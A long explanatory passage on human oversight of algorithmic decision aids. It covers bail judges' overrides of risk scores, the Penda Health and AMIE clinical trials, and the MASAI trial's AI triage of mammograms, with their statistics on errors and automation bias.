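To estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below a given risk score were released, the researchers use the rota that assigns judges to cases. Defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% have a misconduct rate of 12% among those they release, and judges who release 90% have a rate of 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14%. The researchers repeat this for many cutoffs and find, for each judge, the cutoff that would release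 the same share of all defendants as the judge does. If a judge whose release rate matched the cutoff in this example had a misconduct rate of 16%, her discretion would have added 2 percentage points.

Using the random assignment, the researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the remaining 10% did better. Without it, the data would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

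The estimate depends on extending the line correctly, and on judges trying to follow the law. Bail judges in this city may consider a fact only if it is relevant to the risk of misconduct. A judge who released a risky defendant because he was caring for a sick parent might have a good moral reason, but the method would count her decision as a poor prediction. The results were similar when the researchers used other ways of extending the line, weighted types of misconduct by their social cost, or looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. A hidden motive is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. However, an arrest is an imperfect measure of whether someone committed a crime.

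### What distinguishes the better judges

The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. The main difference seems to be how they used facts that the algorithm did not have.

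Judges receive a report that describes the charges in detail and may mention homelessness, signs of mental illness or a threat to a victim. They usually decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes. They have little chance to learn of a rare but decisive fact that the risk score omits (a "broken leg") by talking to the defendant, so their skill depends on recognising which facts in the report matter.

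The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted, which predict more. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The earlier arrest distracted them, since it had almost no bearing on the next defendant.

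In a survey about when they set money bail, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. These are self-reports, and the researchers describe their evidence on the causes of skill as suggestive. They also found that the better judges' decisions were both more accurate and fairer, so accuracy and equal treatment did not conflict here.

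Discretion can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced the scores, partly because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. An algorithm that treated everyone consistently could still contribute to racial disparities if judges applied it unevenly.

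Public pressure does not seem to improve judgement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants, as the algorithm recommended, then returned to their usual decisions afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the judges were more cautious but not noticeably better at telling who was dangerous.

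### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

The judges in that city always saw the algorithm's advice, so the study cannot show how they would have decided without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2024) compared decisions made with and without such advice in a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score. The judge received the score's recommendation in randomly selected cases and always made the final decision. The recommendations did not improve the accuracy of decisions to impose cash bail, which requires a defendant to pay for release.

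Randomisation allows a comparison even though nobody knows what every defendant would have done if released without cash bail. If a trial randomly assigns 1,000 cases to have the score and 1,000 to go without it, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend.

| Result, with invented numbers | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, and the defendant offends | 120 | 110 |
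| No cash bail, and the defendant does not offend | 680 | 660 |
| Cash bail | 200 | 230 |

With the score, 10 fewer defendants offend after release without cash bail. The judge must therefore have imposed cash bail on about 10 more people who would have offended and, by the same reasoning, on about 20 more who would not have. The score has led to about 10 fewer missed offences but about 20 more cases of needless cash bail, so overall accuracy has fallen. The score could still be worthwhile if a missed offence does more than twice as much harm as needless cash bail. A finding about accuracy alone, like the one in the trial, is therefore not enough to judge whether the score is worthwhile.

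An unchanged average can also hide different effects on different people. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary trial data, examined the Public Safety Assessment, a score that helps judges decide whom to release. The analysis suggested that the score may have prevented needlessly harsh decisions about women at every risk level, while encouraging stricter decisions about men with high scores. The researchers regard this evidence as only potentially suggestive.

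The lack of improvement fits the wider literature. *Man and Machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in research on how judges respond to advice.

### Who should be free to override

The results from the mid-Atlantic city suggest that following the algorithm strictly would reduce misconduct on average without detaining more people. The case against doing so is that judges who improve on the algorithm could no longer override it, and nobody could correct a technical fault like the one in Allegheny County, where the score was wrong.

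Angelova and colleagues argue that no single rule on overrides suits every judge. Ideally, a court would give the most skilled judges wide discretion and restrict the others, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably tell them apart. The researchers suggest training judges to focus on relevant facts the algorithm lacks, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. They have not tested whether such training would improve weaker judges.

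## Clinicians checking language-model advice: Kenyan clinics and Google's AMIE

The bail judges worked mainly from a written report and had little chance to learn anything new at the hearing. A clinician can usually ask the patient another question, which should make a system's mistakes easier to catch. How much easier depends on whether she meets the patient before the advice arrives, after it arrives, or not at all.

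In a network of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician sees the patient, and a language model interrupts if it finds a problem in the clinician's notes. In a system that Google has tested with actors playing patients, the model interviews the patient, and a physician then reads the transcript and decides what to tell the patient.

### A model that interrupts

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year of supervised practice, see most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks a patient's electronic record while the clinical officer is still writing it.

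The record has separate fields for the main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinician finishes one, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her decision or keep it.

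Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. At first the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also decided that missing vital signs deserved a red alert. Early versions issued red alerts for other gaps in the patient's history as well. Penda considered many of these reasonable, but relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue and because acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' routine too much.

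### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The comparison covers nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The model ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

Physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The table gives the results for the main study period, which began on 1 March. The error rates follow from the reductions Korom and colleagues published.

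| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) |

The raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits even when clinicians had the tool. When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the raters did not know which group a visit belonged to, this disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

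A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the written record. If a clinician asked a question but did not write down the answer, that looked like an error. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement in history-taking may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Wrong prescriptions also became less common, which is harder to attribute to fuller notes.

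The tool had less effect on diagnosis and treatment until Penda pressed clinicians to use it. In the first month, errors were 17% less common in history-taking and 14% less common in testing with the tool, but the effects on diagnosis and treatment were too small to distinguish from zero. At the start, 35 to 40% of visits with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the group that never saw the alerts. Penda then appointed coaches at each clinic and showed clinicians how their own rate compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

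The colours gave some indication of whether a diagnosis was right, but they were far from reliable. The raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red response for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. For tests, the colours showed no relationship with the raters' judgement, with an error rate of 29% after red and 31% after green.

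Fewer errors in the visit records did not lead to a measurable improvement in how patients felt. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Their reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek further care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had been hoping for those medicines.

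OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors work for OpenAI, and ten work for Penda. Both organisations had reason to want a good result. The raters did not know which group each visit came from, which limits how far that interest could have affected their ratings.

### A trial that followed the patients

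*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to measure patient outcomes, which began four days after the first study ended. In the trial, 103 clinical officers across all 16 Penda clinics treated 9,691 patients, with or without AI Consult by random assignment. Three of the paper's authors work for Penda and none work for OpenAI.

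The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group it belonged to.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, which makes this reversal less surprising. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another contributed 90 and 585. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial does not show that the tool helped. In absolute terms, the data are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with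 the tool to 1 more.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. An effect that large now seems unlikely, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better records, with 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for both diagnosis and treatment plan. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so an error in the record often has no visible effect two weeks later. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas the earlier study found clear reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors only after the coaching began. Some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool in the spring.

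The trial is more informative about human oversight. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in at most 195 of these, so they set aside some or all of it in at least 521. The panel therefore considered most of the clinicians' 805 departures from the advice unjustified.

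That standard is imperfect because the panel worked from records, while the clinicians saw the patients. Some red alerts also failed to account for relevant facts. A clinician in the earlier study complained that the tool flagged injections even when the patient was recorded as vomiting everything. A patient who cannot keep a tablet down may need an injection, so the clinician would be right to override that alert.

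The trial recorded 33 hospitalisations and deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. It also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment.

### Harmful advice from the earlier version

Sivanathan and colleagues cite a more worrying result from sixteen Penda clinics in Kenya. Harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians fully or partly adopted 59% of them. The result comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which studied an earlier version of AI Consult. That version also used GPT-4o, but it ran only when the clinician clicked a button, and then returned several paragraphs of advice. It had no colours and did not interrupt clinicians. Sivanathan and colleagues describe the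 study as prospective, but it was retrospective, using records from July to September 2024.

A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 encounters and found potentially harmful advice in 115, rating the concern major in 37 and minor in 78. Clinicians adopted the advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in 42, a total of 67 (58%). (The reported 59% seems to come from adding two rounded percentages.) Such advice reached the final record in 4.6% of all encounters. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient who had been harmed, although these checks would miss anyone who went elsewhere for care and did not report the harm.

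The most common fault was an inappropriate medicine (54 cases), and the most common omission was a critical alternative diagnosis (37 cases). A later audit of the cases marked as major found that most involved another kind of omission, in which the model endorsed an unsuitable test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Many of these cases were also matters of judgement, and a single reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37.

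The audit matters for the study's most striking claim, that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on helpful advice (22%). If the harmful advice was to keep an existing plan, a clinician could adopt it by doing nothing. Helpful advice usually required a change, and in 62% of encounters clinicians changed nothing in response to the model. Some of the gap may therefore be due to inertia rather than a failure to tell good advice from bad.

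Leaving a plan unchanged could itself be harmful. Before clinicians consulted the model, 37% of the records already contained a safety concern. The advice removed or reduced the risk in 118 encounters, but in 362 others the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite the model's helpful guidance.

Some of the advice was bad because the model didn't account for local context. It read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A local clinician can dismiss such errors at once, but in a parallel study, Penda's clinicians reported that poorly adapted answers made them lose confidence in the tool. This may be one reason they ignored so much of its good advice.

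These figures do not apply to the automatic version. In the later trial, the panel judged 4.2% of red alerts unsafe to some degree. That sample contained only the most serious warnings, whereas the 7.8% refers to complete consultations that clinicians had requested.

### A physician who signs the draft

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) talks to the patient first, by text chat, and the physician comes in later. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which may take a history but may not offer the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. Nearly all of the paper's authors work for Google.

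The system first asks broad questions, then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions that could distinguish between them. Finally, it summarises the patient's answers and invites corrections. A second component checks every reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply if necessary. A third drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan.

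The physician sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side, and can edit everything except the transcript. She either signs the message or arranges a follow-up consultation, and she remains responsible for the decision. She can do this review at any time, so nobody has to supervise the conversation as it happens.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They performed each one three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (roles that often involve supervision by a physician). Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers could not give advice and had to write the same kinds of documents. Experienced primary care physicians reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them, and other physicians graded the results.

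| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Drafts that the reviewer signed, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The human groups were at a disadvantage because clinicians do not normally take a history by text while withholding their opinions. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. No group worked as usual, so the experiment cannot show whether g-AMIE with a reviewer is better or worse than an ordinary appointment.

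Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. Differences between the physicians or tasks in the two studies may explain part of the saving. Reviewing g-AMIE's drafts took slightly longer than reviewing drafts written by people, probably because g-AMIE's notes were wordier.

The results for the reviewers are less encouraging. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Some edits had other purposes, such as shortening the note or adding that the patient might need more urgent care, and the effect on treatment plans was smaller. But the graders approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and their usual complaint was that she had not edited the notes appropriately. A physician's signature confirms that she has accepted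 responsibility, but it is weaker evidence that she has caught the errors.

The order of work may contribute to this. A Penda clinician writes down her own diagnosis before the model comments on it, so the record shows what she thought first. A physician reviewing g-AMIE's draft reads a proposed diagnosis before forming her own. That could encourage automation bias, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no group of reviewers who worked from the transcript alone.

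### AMIE with 100 real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE in a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments chatted with it up to five days before seeing their clinician. Unlike g-AMIE, this newer version told patients which diagnoses were possible, with a warning to discuss them at the appointment.

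The study included only patients with a single complaint whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care. It excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Patients also had to speak English and use a computer instead of a phone.

A physician watched every conversation live over a video call. She was to stop it if the patient asked, or if she saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, marked distress caused by the chat, or any potential for clinical harm. Afterwards, she spoke to the patient and corrected any errors she had noticed. The patient's own clinician then received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

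No supervisor stopped a conversation. With only 100 patients, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, and the result applies only to patients without an apparent emergency. Sivanathan and colleagues call the design responsible but note that it is the opposite of autonomous triage, because the most dangerous cases never reached the system.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and had it among the first three in 75%. The clinicians could read the list before they saw the patient, so it may have influenced the diagnoses that later counted as correct. Graders who did not know whose work they were rating found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in diagnosis or in the safety of treatment plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.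 The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it cannot show whether the conversation improved patients' care.

### Facts that never reach the record

In all these arrangements, the person and the model can both miss a fact the patient has not mentioned. The reviewer's chance of finding that fact differs from one arrangement to another.

Alerts appear while the Penda clinician is still with the patient, so if one points out a gap in the history, she can fill it with a question or an examination. Errors in history-taking fell more than any other kind. But the model receives only what she has typed. In the first Penda study, staff filed 12 patient safety reports. In three of these cases, AI Consult could not have helped because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

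In other reports, the model's warnings did not reach the clinician or did not change her mind. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had issued several red alerts. Red alerts did not appear reliably that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat also died. The model had flagged the danger, but the clinician was in the comparison group and could not see its alerts.

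The physician who reviews g-AMIE's draft does not see the patient, but she has a transcript of every question and answer, so she can check whether the draft matches the conversation. It is harder for her to notice a question that g-AMIE should have asked, because she has to think of it herself while reading a fluent account that does not mention it. For each scenario, examiners listed ten warning symptoms to ask about. On average, g-AMIE elicited 64% of them, while the two human groups elicited 40% and 52%. Reviewers nevertheless signed 93% of g-AMIE's drafts.

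Knowing many of the missing symptoms may not have changed the decision. The graders, who knew the correct diagnosis, judged that there was too little information for a decision in only 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases. But the patients were actors with a script, and Sivanathan and colleagues object that actors don't leave things out, as real patients do, because they don't know to mention them. If a real patient never mentions that her headache peaked within seconds, and g-AMIE never asks, the transcript will look like an ordinary account of a headache. The reviewer can arrange a follow-up consultation, but she needs a reason to suspect that something is missing, and a well-reasoned draft may not give her one, as with OncoRounds.

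In the Boston study, by contrast, every patient saw a clinician who could repeat questions and examine them. That makes the clinician much more likely to discover an unmentioned symptom, but it saves her less time than signing a draft would. It also works only if the patient can wait for the appointment, which is why the earlier screening for emergencies mattered so much.

The version of AMIE in Boston keeps a running list of relevant information it still lacks, which it uses to choose its next question. Including that list in the draft might narrow the gap between these arrangements, because a reviewing physician who saw that nobody had asked about a warning sign would have a specific reason to call the patient before signing. The list would not help if the model had failed to recognise that a question was relevant, or if the patient had answered it wrongly.

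## Breast screening: using an AI score to assign radiologists

In the clinics in Nairobi and Boston, every patient saw a clinician, whatever the model advised. A screening programme can also vary how many people check each case. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, a breast X-ray. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Nearly all the women screened are healthy, so most second readings change nothing, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Their Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether an AI score could be used to identify the examinations that most need a second reader.

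### One radiologist or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. Software assigned each woman after the radiographer had taken her images. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women and radiographers did not. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

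In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to study the images before switching on the marks. The program separately flagged the top 1% of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

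A radiologist therefore still approved every decision, which is the closest of the three forms of oversight. But the people who set the cutoff at 10 decided how closely radiologists would check thousands of cases.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results for all participants in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round.

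| Result | AI group | Comparison group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Fewer readings alone would not be expected to raise detection, so the scores or the marks probably helped. The trial introduced both at once, so it could not separate their effects.

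The result for interval cancers is weaker than Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening: Fewer missed cancer cases*, suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so the method met this criterion. But the confidence interval also includes no difference, and a gap of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

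Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (confidence interval 76.4–84.2%) and 73.8% in the comparison group (68.9–78.3%), while specificity was 98.5% in both. These sensitivities are based only on cancers found at screening or before the next round, of which there were 420 in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, so the comparison group probably contained dozens that nobody had yet found. Some will appear at later screenings. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those, known as overdiagnosis, exposes women to needless treatment.

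Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not rise. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least abnormal-looking grade. Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI helps find clinically relevant cancers early. That is plausible for many of the additional cancers, but two years of follow-up cannot show how many women benefited.

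### When a second reader is worth the time

The saving in work follows from simple arithmetic. If two radiologists read each of 10,000 examinations, they make 20,000 readings. If one radiologist reads 9,000 of the examinations and two read the other 1,000, the total is 9,000 + 2,000 = 11,000 readings, a saving of 45%. In general:

share of readings saved = (1 − share of examinations read twice) / 2

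In MASAI, only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, which would imply a saving of about 46%. The actual saving was slightly smaller, mainly because the total includes about 2,000 consensus meetings in each group, in which two radiologists discuss a difficult case. The researchers did not measure the time saved, and a suspicious image may take longer to read than a normal one.

Giving fewer readings to low-scoring examinations makes sense only if the score separates women by risk. Lång and colleagues report a large separation in the first 80,000 participants.

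| Score | Examinations in the AI group | Cancers found | Share with a cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.02% |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 0.47% |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 7.2% |

The general rule for dividing work between a system and a person is known as learning to defer. The system should pass a case to a person when:

person's expected loss + cost of the person's time < system's expected loss

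Suppose a missed cancer counts as a loss of 1,000 units and each reading as a loss of 1 unit. One radiologist misses a fifth of cancers, and two together miss a tenth. These figures are invented, and the example ignores needless recalls. The expected losses per woman below use the shares above as the chance of cancer.

| Score | No reader, woman cleared | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
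| 1–7 | 0.2 | 0.04 + 1 = 1.04 | 0.02 + 2 = 2.02 |
| 8–9 | 4.7 | 0.94 + 1 = 1.94 | 0.47 + 2 = 2.47 |
| 10 | 72 | 14.4 + 1 = 15.4 | 7.2 + 2 = 9.2 |

Total loss is lowest with no reader for scores of 1 to 7, one for 8 and 9, and two for 10. If a missed cancer counted as a loss of 3,000 units, a second reader would also be worthwhile for scores of 8 and 9. In MASAI, a radiologist read even the lowest-scoring images, which is more cautious than using no reader, as in the first row. Lång and colleagues note that this also avoids the legal and ethical uncertainty of letting AI clear a woman without a radiologist.

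### Training a system to defer

MASAI used a fixed cutoff, regardless of which radiologist would read the image. A system that learns when to defer needs past cases that include the image, the true outcome and a human reader's decision. One method trains one model to estimate the chance of cancer and another to estimate the chance that the reader will make a mistake on that image. The system then compares the expected loss from using the first model's prediction with the expected loss from deferring to the reader.

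Another method trains a single model that can answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer". During training, the model receives a penalty if it answers wrongly. If it defers, it receives a penalty if the reader's recorded judgement was wrong, plus a further penalty for using the reader's time. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Because the model will defer the cases that readers handle well, it can become poor at them and concentrate on the cases it keeps. In practice, developers replace the penalty with a smooth approximation, because training works by small adjustments and a count of errors does not change smoothly.

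Both methods depend on the system's estimate of its own errors. Suppose the program mistakes certain cancers for normal tissue, and so puts a woman's chance of cancer at 0.02% when the true chance is 5%. With the figures above, the rule would clear her without a radiologist's review, at an expected loss of 50 units. Review by two radiologists would reduce that to 7, including their time. The mistaken estimate both causes the error and keeps the case from the radiologists who might correct it.

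It is not unusual for cancers to receive low scores. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening. Under the MASAI rules, the rest would have had one reader, although a second reader could not have found any that were invisible on the image. A US study of AI risk categories, reported by Imaging Technology News (2025), found that the elevated-risk category contained 74.4% of the cancers diagnosed within a year, while radiologists had caught 88.6%. Adding the intermediate category raised the AI's share to 94.0%, but the two categories covered 41.8% of all examinations. A programme that lowers its cutoff to include more of these cancers therefore loses much of the reduction in radiologists' workload.

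The rule can also fail because the reader changes. A model trained on the decisions of experienced radiologists will send the wrong cases to a beginner, or to someone whose skills have declined from lack of practice. Even the same radiologist may read differently once the system has sorted her work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support*. They gave three radiologists 758 old mammograms to read, half from women who had developed cancer within two years, without telling the radiologists how common cancer was. The radiologists caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. In ordinary screening, the figures for the same images had been 61% and 98%.

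The researchers think the radiologists noticed that cancer was common in the list and became quicker to suspect it. Prevalence may not explain the whole change, though, because the original readers were different people and the study radiologists knew their decisions would not affect any patient. The opposite effect is a greater worry for examinations with low scores, where cancer is rare. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says people miss more targets as those targets become rarer. In MASAI, a single radiologist reading the images that scored 1 to 7 would encounter one detectable cancer in about 5,000.

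### Readers who can see the score

MASAI's designers expected the score to influence radiologists and wanted to use that influence. They hoped a high score would make radiologists more alert and a low score would prevent false alarms, but the risk is automation bias.

Radiologists did not simply follow high scores. Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the program placed in the highest risk category, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Lång and colleagues conclude from the unchanged rate of false positives that the AI did not cause a harmful bias, but that rate can reveal only a bias towards accepting false alarms. It stays the same if a low score persuades a radiologist to dismiss a real cancer.

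Experiments with wrong AI output suggest that the second kind is more common. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases.

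The same readers did better on the 14 healthy cases in which the program had raised a false alarm. They correctly cleared 39% of them with AI, compared with 21% without it. This may be partly because low suspicion scores reassured them. In one healthy woman's images, the program's scores were 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, compared with two with it.

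This is direct evidence of automation bias, because the readers had found many of these cancers without help. However, the study was a small pilot, and the researchers had chosen many cases in which the AI was wrong. In a Milan study summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a program's real output instead. When the radiologists read the 758 mammograms again with AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had previously caught and caught 16 that they had missed. Overall, they caught 23 fewer cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The program's threshold came from ordinary screening, and it shifted the radiologists back towards the balance between missed cancers and unnecessary recalls found there. They were more likely to drop a suspicion when the signs were subtle,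 such as a slight asymmetry between the breasts, than when there were several signs of cancer.

These results are compatible with the gains in MASAI, because its program usually gave high scores to the cancers that radiologists could find. Of the first 244 cancers found in the AI group, 208 had scored 10. The trial's average therefore mostly reflects women whom the score could help, and it could hide harm to the few whose cancers scored low. For the same reason, joint tests of people and algorithms include cases where the algorithm is badly wrong.

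A programme can keep radiologists' judgement independent by hiding the AI's output until they have reached a decision. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read examinations without knowing the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a high enough AI score sent an examination to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This approach prevents radiologists from using the AI's marks while reading, and leaves open how they respond to the AI's result at the conference.

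### Symptoms and family history

Screening suits automation better than most of the decisions discussed so far. The only decision is whether to recall the woman, and every examination in MASAI used the same standard views from one type of machine. The outcomes also become known. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a cancer registry later reveals many of the cancers among women who were not recalled. In bail, by contrast, nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. The main exception in screening is overdiagnosis, because nobody can observe how an individual tumour would have developed without treatment.

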